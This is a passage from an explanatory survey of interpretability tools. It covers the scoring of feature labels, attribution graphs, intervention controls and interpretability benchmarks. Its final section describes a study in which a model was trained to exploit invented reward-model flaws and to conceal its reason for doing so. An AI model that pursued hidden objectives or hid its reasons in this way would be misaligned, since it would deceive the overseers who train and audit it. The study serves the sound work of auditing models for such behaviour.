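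### The inactive texts that a test leaves out

Most scoring methods use far more active texts (those that activate the feature) than a random sample would contain. This reduces the work of testing, but it can hide an overly broad label. For example, if a label leads a scorer to accept 45 of 50 active texts and 5 of 50 inactive ones, the balanced accuracy is 90%. But the scorer still wrongly accepts 10% of inactive texts, which would make up most of a random sample.

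Now suppose that the feature is active on 1 text in 1,000. Among 100,000 texts, 100 are active and the scorer accepts 90 of them. It also accepts a tenth of the 99,900 inactive ones, which is 9,990. The share of accepted texts that are truly active is

$$\frac{90}{90+9{,}990}\approx 0.9\%.$$

If the scorer has applied the label correctly, the feature is active on only about 0.9% of the texts that fit the label. Its specificity is still good, because 90% of the texts that activate it fit the label, but its sensitivity is very low. Real features may be active even less often. Paulo and colleagues put the share at less than 0.01% of all texts, which would lower the 0.9% to below 0.1%.

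A scorer that rejects all 50 inactive texts may still wrongly accept many others in the collection. If it wrongly accepts 5% of inactive texts, it would still reject all 50 about 8% of the time, and fewer than 2% of the texts it accepted in the whole collection would be active. For even half of the accepted texts to be active, it could accept no more than about 1 inactive text in 1,100. Measuring an error rate that low takes thousands of random texts. A reader will usually learn more from a few dozen inactive texts chosen to resemble the active ones.

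### When confident labels fail

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the best of OpenAI's labels without relying on random text. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases covered by each label, and the researchers checked whether sentences containing them activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those strings fitted the label. In a manual check, more than 95% of the test sentences were valid.

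On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the words and phrases that their labels covered (precision), and only 50% of the strings that activated them fitted the label (recall). A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, whose label was about colours, was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". The labels did contain some information, since randomly assigned ones had almost no predictive value.

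OpenAI's test consisted of the five texts that activated a neuron most and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on "2000" but never on "2001", with a label that covers both years. Only a text containing "2001" can expose the mistake. If 1 text in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

$$1-(1-0.001)^5\approx 0.5\%.$$

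The label would therefore have an excellent chance of a perfect score, although it is wrong about half of what it covers.

The researchers also tested whether the neurons had the causal effects their labels suggested. For example, they ran a model on "The year after 2023 is" while replacing one neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about another year. If the neuron represented the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal roles suggested by their labels. The 2023 study examined single neurons, which are usually harder to describe than SAE features, so its error rates do not apply to current feature browsers. However, the scoring has the same weakness wherever it uses only a few, randomly chosen inactive texts.

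A related score starts from the label and generates new texts. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers run them through the model and average the highest activation in each text:

$$\bar m = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{x}\max_{t\in x} f(t)$$

Here $f(t)$ is the feature's activation on token $t$ of text $x$. A good label should give a much higher average for the first set. This tests sensitivity more directly than detection does, but five texts can easily miss exceptions. If a feature fails to activate on 1 in 20 of the words its label covers, and each text contains one of those words, chosen at random, the five texts have only a 23% chance of including an exception.

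### Features that skip cases, and labels that fit many features

SAE training can produce exceptions of this kind. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues named the problem feature absorption. A feature seems to represent a concept but is inactive on certain instances, where another feature is active instead. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a similar case from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, in which one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature.

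The sparsity term in the training objective helps explain why. Suppose that the model's activations for "state" are the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, for "begins with sta" and for the word itself. An SAE can reconstruct them with two features, each at an activation of 1, at a sparsity cost of $2\lambda$. It can also use a single feature that points along the sum, at an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ and a cost of about $1.41\lambda$. The reconstruction is equally good, so training favours turning off the general feature on that word. (Real directions are not so tidy.)

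Both labels can accurately describe the texts that activate their features, and both can score well in detection. The active texts for the "sta" feature never include its exception, "state", and few random inactive texts will contain that word. Somebody who relies on the general feature to find every case will miss the exceptions. A browser's test box and feature search can expose these gaps.

An accurate label may also describe many features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features.

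McCann measures how much a label reveals about a feature's identity. Identifying one of $N$ equally likely features takes $\log_2 N$ bits of information. If $n_a$ features share label $a$, the information that labels supply is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a.$$

For this collection, the result is 6.65 of a possible 9.50 bits. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to having about seven features left to choose from after reading the label.

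These figures probably overstate the problem in an ordinary browser. The collection came from a study of circuits, and many of its labels concern singular and plural grammar. McCann also pools features across layers and models, but a reader who knows a feature's layer would not confuse it with one in another layer. Some labels may repeat because the same concept occurs at several stages of a model. However, nine of the features share the label "he" at a single location, so knowing the layer is not always enough to tell features apart. McCann expects automatic labels to repeat even more often but did not test any.

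Detection scores do not penalise this kind of repetition, because the scorer considers one feature at a time. McCann proposes comparing a feature $f$ with $k$ others that tend to be active on the same texts:

$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\left[J(t^{+})>J(t^{-})\right]$$

Here $t^{+}$ is a text that activates $f$ but not its neighbour $g$, $t^{-}$ is one that activates $g$ but not $f$, and $J$ is the scorer's estimate, based on the label for $f$, that a text activates $f$. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test takes about 32 times as much compute as detection. McCann has not yet run it. Until somebody does, readers can check a claim that a model "used its plural-noun feature" only if the claim gives the feature's ID and layer.

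### Shortcuts in the test data

A scorer can also get the right answers without using the label if the pipeline prepared the active and inactive test texts differently. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found such differences in public data. On Neuronpedia's pages for an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, the active texts in the fuzzing tests are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, which falls exactly on the middle token in 91.3% of them. The inactive texts have 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for the active ones. Chen wrote simple rules that ignore both the label and the words, and compared their scores with those of the original language-model scorers.

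| Test data | Rule | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 500 GPT-2 Small features | Accept if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| The same 500 features | Accept unless the number of marks is the one used for inactive texts | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, 12 Gemma 2 2B features | Accept unless the number of marks is the one used for inactive texts | 0.981 | 0.794 |
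| OpenAI, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict activity on the first five texts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The first three rows show balanced accuracies from fuzzing, and the last row shows correlations from simulation. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most active texts first, so the order alone reveals part of the answer.

The middle-token result is less certain than it looks in the table. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code and had to infer which version of the code had produced them. If the positions of the marks in inactive texts are random instead, the rule scores 0.880, and its lead over the language models is no longer statistically clear. The rules based on the number of marks do not depend on those positions. Chen came up with the rule for OpenAI's data only after examining that data, and GPT-4 could not see the order of the texts when it made its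 predictions.

The table therefore shows that the tests can be passed without the label, but it doesn't show that language models passed them that way. For the first 50 GPT-2 features, Chen found 16 texts per scorer where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer. The language models rarely made the same mistakes, though 16 texts are too few to settle the question.

Another experiment also suggests that a scorer can use labels properly. Chen used Jev, a commercial model, to score 49 features by simulation on passages cut at random points, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. The same labels had scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred passages, but those passages were also shorter, and a larger share of them activated the features. The features ranked similarly on the two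 sets (rank correlation 0.732). Chen concludes that the test data can raise scores, but that the study does not show that it distorts comparisons between features.

Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best result that a rule can achieve without the label. Shuffling the labels is another easy control. If a label scores no better than one taken from an unrelated feature, its score is not evidence for the label. SAEBench, a test suite for SAEs, uses detection with unmarked texts, so rules that rely on marks don't work there.

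### How stable a feature's score is

Even with a fair test, a feature's score may depend on which texts happened to be in it. That is what van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a study of SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the source of the texts, the random draw of active examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label. For each change they calculated

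$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. They treat values below 0.5 as poor. When only the random draw changed, the value for detection was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, and for simulation it was around zero on both. In detection and simulation, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten highest from another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

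This instability does not show in the averages. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. A paper can therefore report a reproducible average for a dictionary even when the score for any one feature is mostly due to chance. The study used a single scorer and one layer of each model, so other set-ups may give more consistent scores. Chen's more consistent rankings came from a different scorer with the labels held fixed, which suggests that some do.

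### Finding where the labelling process went wrong

A low score could mean that the SAE produced an incoherent feature or that the labelling model overlooked a pattern, and these problems have different remedies. DECODE, a system built by Kim and colleagues, helps researchers tell them apart by combining automatic evidence with human judgment. It uses three language models to label each feature and scores every label by fuzzing, detection and embedding similarity.

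Users work through three stages. They first compare pairs of similar features and look for arbitrary splits, such as the one between "state" and other "sta" words. They then read the texts that activate a feature and decide whether its labels describe them. Finally, if the labels fail, they decide whether the labels missed a pattern in spelling or form, missed a pattern in context, or had no coherent pattern to describe. Since nobody can do this for every feature, a classifier learns from the user's decisions and extends them to the rest.

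Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours applying DECODE to an SAE with 16,384 features. Based on their classifications, an estimated 45% to 51% of the features were well labelled, and 43% to 47% had no coherent pattern. If these estimates are right, most failures come from the SAE, and a better labelling model would not fix them.

The estimates rest on few human decisions. Each researcher assigned a final category by hand to only about 100 features, and the classifier categorised the rest poorly. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had categorised with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Accuracy, averaged over the five categories, was 0.60 to 0.65 for decisions made by hand and 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. The reference set contains many difficult cases, because DECODE directs users to ambiguous features, but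 it also reflects one person's reading of the categories. The finding that most failures came from the SAE is more credible than the category of any particular feature, but it covers only one SAE at one layer.

A feature that people find meaningless can still get a good automatic score. When Kim and colleagues assigned categories by score thresholds alone, they identified only 10% of the reference features that had no coherent pattern, and classed 58% of those features as well labelled. The three researchers identified 67% to 87% of them in their sessions.

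One researcher read the summary of the three labels before the texts and later had to reverse three decisions. The two who began with the texts didn't have this problem. This observation comes from only three people, but it supports the advice to look for a pattern before reading a feature's label. Another researcher wanted to type in new text to settle doubtful cases, but DECODE did not allow this.

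### What labels are still good for

Defenders of automatic labelling do not usually claim that the labels are reliable. OpenAI called its own labels imperfect when it released them. Van der Ben and colleagues argue for keeping automatic scoring because no other way of describing individual features works at the same scale, and intervention tests cannot yet cover millions of features. Despite their results, Huang and colleagues accept that labels can help people explore hypotheses.

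That defence is convincing for search. A reader who wants features related to medical advice can search the labels, open twenty pages, read some texts and discard the bad matches. A wrong label wastes only a minute. Labels can also help researchers choose which features to inspect first, as long as they do not treat the order as a measurement.

Paulo and colleagues make a stronger argument: scoring costs so little that researchers can filter out bad labels automatically. But filtering depends on a score being meaningful for an individual feature, and the instability results cast doubt on that. Repeating the test on several samples of text, and adding texts that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature, would make filtering safer but reduce the savings.

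Average scores can support a comparison between two SAEs if the texts, the labelling model and the scorer are the same for both. Scores from different papers can't be compared this way. Van der Ben and colleagues found that, for every score and both models they tested, choices in the scoring process together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did. Even when two SAEs are scored the same way, a high average is not evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned, because SAEs trained on models with random weights can score about as well.

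Labels are least suitable as evidence of what a model did on a particular occasion, because even an accurate label usually describes only what activates the feature. Searching the labels for a concept and finding nothing is also weak evidence that no feature responds to it. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the 131,000 features in one SAE for Gemma 2 9B were not active anywhere in their 10 million tokens, so their pipeline had no examples to label them from. If one of those features responded to deception, a search for that word would miss it.

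## Tools that let readers intervene and trace a model's steps

Suppose a "Texas" feature is active whenever a model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might use the feature to work out the answer, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, in which case the feature is active only because the prompt mentions a Texan city. The feature's example texts would look the same either way. To tell the two cases apart, a reader has to change the feature and see whether the answer changes.

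### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero. Steering sets the activation to a value that the reader chooses. For a feature, both use the same formula. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations at a token, and the feature has direction $\mathbf{d}$ and activation $f$, then changing its activation to $v$ gives

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (v-f)\,\mathbf{d}.$$

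Ablation means setting $v=0$. In its Golden Gate Bridge experiment, Anthropic steered the model by setting $v$ to ten times the feature's highest observed value. A feature is inactive on most text, so zero is an ordinary value for it. Zero can be unusual for a neuron, so researchers often set the neuron to its average activation instead.

In activation patching, the new value comes from another run of the model. In the version that Lan and colleagues describe, a researcher copies the activation of one component $k$ from a "clean" prompt into a run on a "corrupted" one. The component's score is

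$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}} \text{ with } a_k^{\text{clean}} \text{ in place of } a_k^{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big).$$

Here $M$ is the model, $a_k$ is the component's activation, and $F$ is a measure of the output, such as the difference between two tokens' logits. In Sharkey and colleagues' example of the two capitals, Italy is the clean prompt and France the corrupted one, and $F$ could be Rome's logit minus Paris's. If $F$ is −6 on the France prompt and rises to 1 after the patch, the component scores 7. If $F$ is 5 on the Italy prompt, this one component has closed 7 of the 11 points between the two prompts. (These numbers are invented.)

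A high score suggests that the component carries information about the difference between these two prompts. Lan and colleagues also check that every component of a proposed circuit is needed, by testing whether removing any one of them makes the circuit's behaviour less like the model's. They warn that a badly chosen corrupted prompt can push activations outside their normal range and produce spurious scores, so readers should try several pairs of prompts. Patching a single direction instead of a whole component can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, a problem called the subspace patching illusion.

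### Controls for an intervention

Almost any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its output, so readers need something to compare an intervention with. One control is to make changes of the same size as the change to the feature, $|v-f|\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert$, in, say, 20 random directions. If the feature's direction were no different from the random ones, it would have the largest effect only about 1 time in 21.

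This control is fairly easy to pass. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues suspect in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that random directions may fall into dimensions that are relatively inactive in the model. An unrelated feature that is active on the same prompt is a harder test, because the model probably uses its direction for something.

Readers can also test an intervention at several strengths. An effect that grows steadily from the feature's normal range is more convincing than one that appears only at ten times the feature's maximum. The same change should not affect unrelated text. If suppressing the Texas feature also stops the model from completing "The opposite of hot is", the intervention has damaged the model more generally, and a wrong capital is weak evidence about what the feature represents. Lan and colleagues recommend testing steering on varied benchmarks because its effects can weaken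 on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has a public observability interface for auditing models. It displays the neurons active on a prompt in clusters and lets users suppress them. A user's comment on the laboratory's launch announcement shows why such interventions need controls. The user had asked a Llama model how many times the letter r appears in "berry", and the model had answered zero. The user found clusters related to currency and Indian cities, took them to be about rupees (abbreviated "Rs"), and suppressed them. The model then correctly answered two.

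The explanation is appealing, but the comment doesn't mention a control. Suppressing the same number of unrelated neurons might also have changed the answer from zero to another number, and two is a likely guess. A reader could test this, and could also ask the model how many t's are in "butter". If the rupee explanation is right, suppressing the original neurons shouldn't help with that question.

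Transluce's founders want this kind of checking to happen in public. They argue that companies can't be the primary judges of their own systems' safety, because commercial priorities create a conflict of interest. They plan to release tools as open source, apply them to open-weight models where anyone can examine the analyses, and only then take the tested methods to AI companies and governments. One commenter asked how the tools would work on closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose neurons the public can't suppress.

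### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph helps readers choose which components to test by intervention, because it shows which features could have led to a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the current method in March 2025, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version on 29 May. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of the Anthropic Fellows programme wrote the software library, circuit-tracer. Decode Research, which supports Neuronpedia, added it to that site so that readers can make graphs without writing code.

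Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The method builds a replacement model by swapping the MLPs for transcoders, which use features to approximate the MLPs' outputs. A per-layer transcoder approximates the output of one MLP, while a cross-layer transcoder's features can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. Even with the largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts.

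To study one prompt, the software therefore builds a *local* replacement model. At every layer and token, it adds back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as a fixed error term. It also keeps attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The error terms force the output to match the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way inside.

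The graph of this local model has four kinds of node: input tokens, active features, error nodes and possible output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. Because the method holds attention and normalisation fixed, the input to a feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a reader who traces a path back to an error node can go no further.

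Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and the software prunes most of them. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If $\hat A$ is the resulting table of edges, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat A)^{-1} - I.$$

By default, it keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine in ten nodes. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a node that works against the answer counts as much as one that supports it.

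Two scores measure how much of the computation the features capture. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from input tokens rather than from errors:

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}} I_n}{\sum_{\text{tokens}} I_n + \sum_{\text{errors}} I_n},$$

where $I_n$ is the influence of node $n$ on the output. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence. Suppose that a token leads through two features to the output, and that at each of the three steps 10% of the input comes from an error node. Completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, and it would fall to 0.53 if the chain had six steps. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", a graph from cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.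 A graph from per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

### From Dallas to Austin, and on to Sacramento

Readers can test the question about Texas from the start of this section on Google's Gemma-2-2B. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the tools in *circuit-tracer*, and the PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists the website's controls.

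1. In Neuronpedia's circuit tracer, choose "New Graph" and enter "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Check that "Austin" is among the output tokens, and note the graph's scores if they are available.
2. Start at "Austin" and follow the strongest edges backwards. Read the example texts of each feature on the way before accepting its label. There should be features for Texas, followed by features that promote the word "Austin".
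3. Pin the Texas features, click "Steer", and reduce them. Record how the probability of "Austin" changes at several strengths.
4. Make a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and note the layer, number and activation of the features for California.
5. Return to the Dallas prompt. Set the Texas features to zero and the California features to the values from the Oakland run, at the matching tokens. In the library, each change is a line giving a layer, a token position, a feature number and a new value.
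6. Repeat the changes with unrelated features and with random directions of the same size.

If the model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step to reach the answer, the swap should make "Sacramento" more likely and "Austin" less likely. The controls should not favour "Sacramento". Gemma-2-2B is small enough to run on the free version of Google Colab, a service that runs code on Google's computers.

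The result may well be mixed, because the published graph for this prompt also contains shortcuts from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. "Austin" could therefore keep some of its probability even if the Texas step is real. The size of the drop in probability is then more informative than whether the top answer changes.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention patterns held fixed, changing a feature nearly always has the predicted effect on the features it connects to directly, because the experiment uses the same fixed connections as the graph. A fall in the "say Austin" features is therefore weak evidence that the graph is right. A stronger test is whether the change in those features then affects the answer as the graph predicts.

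One prompt can't show that the model generally finds capitals this way, so a careful reader would repeat the swap with a list of cities chosen in advance and count the failures. The tool also offers three sets of transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, one per-layer and two cross-layer. A Texas step that appears with only one set may be a quirk of that set. The PyPI package comes from a different repository than the one Hanna and colleagues name, so anyone reporting a result should say which version they used.

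### What happened when other groups tried it

*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, August 2025) is a joint report from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. By then EleutherAI had written its own open-source version of the method, Goodfire had built one internally, and users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. According to the report, these efforts reproduced many of the original findings, and the graphs were generally sensible, though they had missing pieces and some components that nobody could interpret. Several contributors to the report had also developed the original method or circuit-tracer, so the separate implementations are better evidence than the report's overall verdict.

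The Dallas graph comes from this report. In another example, Hanna and a colleague studied sentences that begin "Because the suspect changed the file", which can continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". They found features in Llama 3.2 1B that track where clauses end, and intervening on these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

Goodfire's researchers studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Hanna and others had already published a circuit for this behaviour. Goodfire's graph showed a less tidy result, a collection of rough rules. Some features promoted larger numbers only after particular years, others promoted them after any year, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The researchers noted that this differed somewhat from the earlier account, probably because sparse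 transcoders favour narrow features. Both accounts might be fair at different levels of detail, but a reader who saw only one would not suspect that the other existed.

The groups also found that one measure of transcoder quality can improve while another gets worse. In one experiment, they trained transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. The gap in predictions (measured by KL divergence) fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score, which reflects how complete the graph is, got slightly worse, from 0.723 to 0.705.

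Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from only about 25% of the prompts they tried, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the research. "Satisfying" is a subjective standard, and published case studies come mostly from the successes. Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on cases where a known weakness of the method mattered little, and that in many other cases this weakness made the graphs "essentially useless".

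### When attention does the work

The graph's weakness is attention, because it shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on tokens that follow "(b)", but left out how the model had determined that 1945 was correct. In further experiments, the researchers found "correct answer" features that played a crucial role, but they had to look for them by hand.

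They proposed tracing attention to pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens involved, and noted that the number of pairs grows very quickly. A later paper listed in *ADAG* (2026), "Tracing attention computation through feature interactions" (2025), addresses this problem. As of August 2025, nobody had reproduced such an extension on open models. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since released one through Neuronpedia, and readers can use it to make graphs with two additions. LORSA replaces attention layers with sparse components that are easier to interpret, and QK tracing looks for the features that made one token attend to another. Readers can now investigate questions they couldn't answer with the 2025 tool, but replacing the attention layers also adds another way in which the substitute model may differ from the real one.

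The standard graph also omits inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model makes something up, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. Readers can make the same kind of comparison with any two prompts that differ in one detail.

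### How far the substitute can drift

Even with attention set aside, an edge in the graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects, which is good, but many edges could still be wrong.

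They also disturbed both models in the same way and compared the results. One layer later, the changes in activations pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences accumulated over later layers, so readers have reason to trust short links more than long chains and to test long chains directly. The developers think their circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level".

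Some differences come from the transcoder's design. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, per-layer transcoders showed features for the city and the country reinforcing each other over several layers. Cross-layer transcoders merged the repeated steps, which made the graph easier to read but hid this mutual reinforcement. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* describes a similar problem with addition. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs show tables of remembered combinations. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures like the helix because training rewards them for preserving information but not the shape in which it is arranged.

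Error nodes are a more visible problem, and on some prompts they account for most of the computation. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, with diminishing returns. A reader can at least check the scores first and distrust a neat explanation if most of the influence in the graph comes from errors.

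### Choices that shape the picture

Researchers decide how much of a graph to show. The figures below, from Ameisen and colleagues, are for one prompt that asks for an acronym.

| Pruning threshold (approximate share of influence kept) | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The graph with 27 nodes, which most readers would prefer, is simple partly because it leaves things out. Even before pruning, circuit-tracer considers at most 7,500 features by default. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same limit on the grounds that the remaining features are unlikely to matter.

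Researchers then group features with similar roles into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues say this is necessary because a dictionary may divide one concept among many features. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. But the grouping is subjective. In a graph about Michael Jordan, they included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They also chose not to measure how well their simplified diagrams explain the output, since the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull. Readers can check a diagram by looking at the full graph behind it, if it is available, and trying to group the features themselves.

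Later work has tried to automate some of these choices. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups and labels nodes automatically. This is still only a partial solution. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to a model that also processes images, still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. Researchers can also limit their own choices by stating beforehand what a claim requires. In their 2026 study of whether models plan rhymes, for example, Hanna and Ameisen required a feature that predicts the rhyming word before the model writes it and that affects the word when someone changes the feature.

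### How hard to push

Researchers also choose the strength and layers of the follow-up intervention. Ameisen and colleagues found that setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, so they usually set it to the negative of its normal value, and sometimes to a larger negative multiple. In the acronym example, setting a "say _A" feature to −1 times its normal value had only a minor effect, while −5 times had a clear one. They also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

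The researchers explain that a supernode usually captures only part of a mechanism, so they have to push it harder to make up for the rest. That is plausible, but a strong push can also break the model in ways that happen to fit the hypothesis. In their addition example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59. When they suppressed features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which is consistent with adding 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. They advise taking such arithmetic "with a grain of salt".

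A reader can separate the two explanations by giving the control features the same advantages as the original ones. If the original experiment used −5 times the normal activation and the best of ten layer ranges, each unrelated feature should also get a change of the same size and its own best range out of ten. Repeating a published intervention with circuit-tracer's default setting may also give a different result from the same features. Ameisen and colleagues mostly used constrained patching, which blocks knock-on effects inside the chosen range of layers, whereas circuit-tracer defaults to iterative patching, which allows them.

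## Tests in which the right answer is known

A claim can pass every check in a feature browser or circuit tracer and still be wrong, and those checks do not show how often that happens. To find out, researchers test a method on questions whose answers they fixed in advance and count how many of its results are correct. High accuracy is a reason to trust the method on open questions, if those questions resemble the test questions.

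### Networks with a known circuit

The surest way to know a network's circuit is to build the network from a known program. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The program might sort a sequence or count how often each token has appeared. The compiler fixes which component carries out which step, so a reader can compare the circuit that an interpretability method returns with the true one. If the true circuit has 20 connections and the method returns 25, of which 15 are correct, it has found 75% of the true connections, and 40% of the connections it returned are wrong.

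Most weights in a compiled network are zero, which is unusual in trained networks, so a method that succeeds on compiled networks may fail on trained ones. InterpBench, a collection that Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues released in 2024, uses trained networks instead. During training, the researchers replace a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, and penalise the network if its output doesn't change as the chosen program's would under the same swap. They also penalise any effect from components outside the circuit meant to implement the program. The resulting weights are more like those of an ordinary model, although the networks are small and a person still chose the algorithm.

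### Shared tasks and simple competitors

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods on the same four tasks in five models. The full correct circuit is known only for the model taken from InterpBench, so for the others MIB scores a proposed circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. In the published results, the best methods either estimated the effect of patching each connection or learned which connections to remove. A second track tests how well methods locate a variable that the task requires, such as the carried digit in an addition. A method trained on examples of the variable did best on this track, and SAE features did no better than individual neurons.

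SAEBench, also from 2025, applies eight measures to more than 200 SAEs. It found that better scores on the usual measures, such as reconstruction at a given sparsity, did not reliably lead to better results in practical tasks. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, was slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at keeping concepts separate.

AxBench, from a Stanford group in the same year, compares SAEs with simpler methods for steering and concept detection on two Gemma 2 models. For steering, plain prompting worked best and fine-tuning came second. For detecting a concept, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task. However, these simpler methods need somebody to name the concept first. SAEs can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which AxBench doesn't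 test.

These results all come from the original publications. MIB has a public leaderboard that accepts new entries, so anyone who quotes a ranking should give its date.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Safety researchers want to know whether a model has a hidden aim, which is a very different question from whether it has a circuit for addition. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test in which one team deliberately gave a model such an aim. The team taught Claude 3.5 Haiku a list of 52 invented flaws in reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The team then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the flaws and never to admit why.

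The team also had to check that the known answer was right, because the model might have learned 47 unrelated habits instead of a single objective. They therefore looked at the five flaws they had left out of the second stage. The model exploited those too, which is good evidence for a single objective, because the only thing that connects them to the other 47 is that reward models supposedly favour them all.

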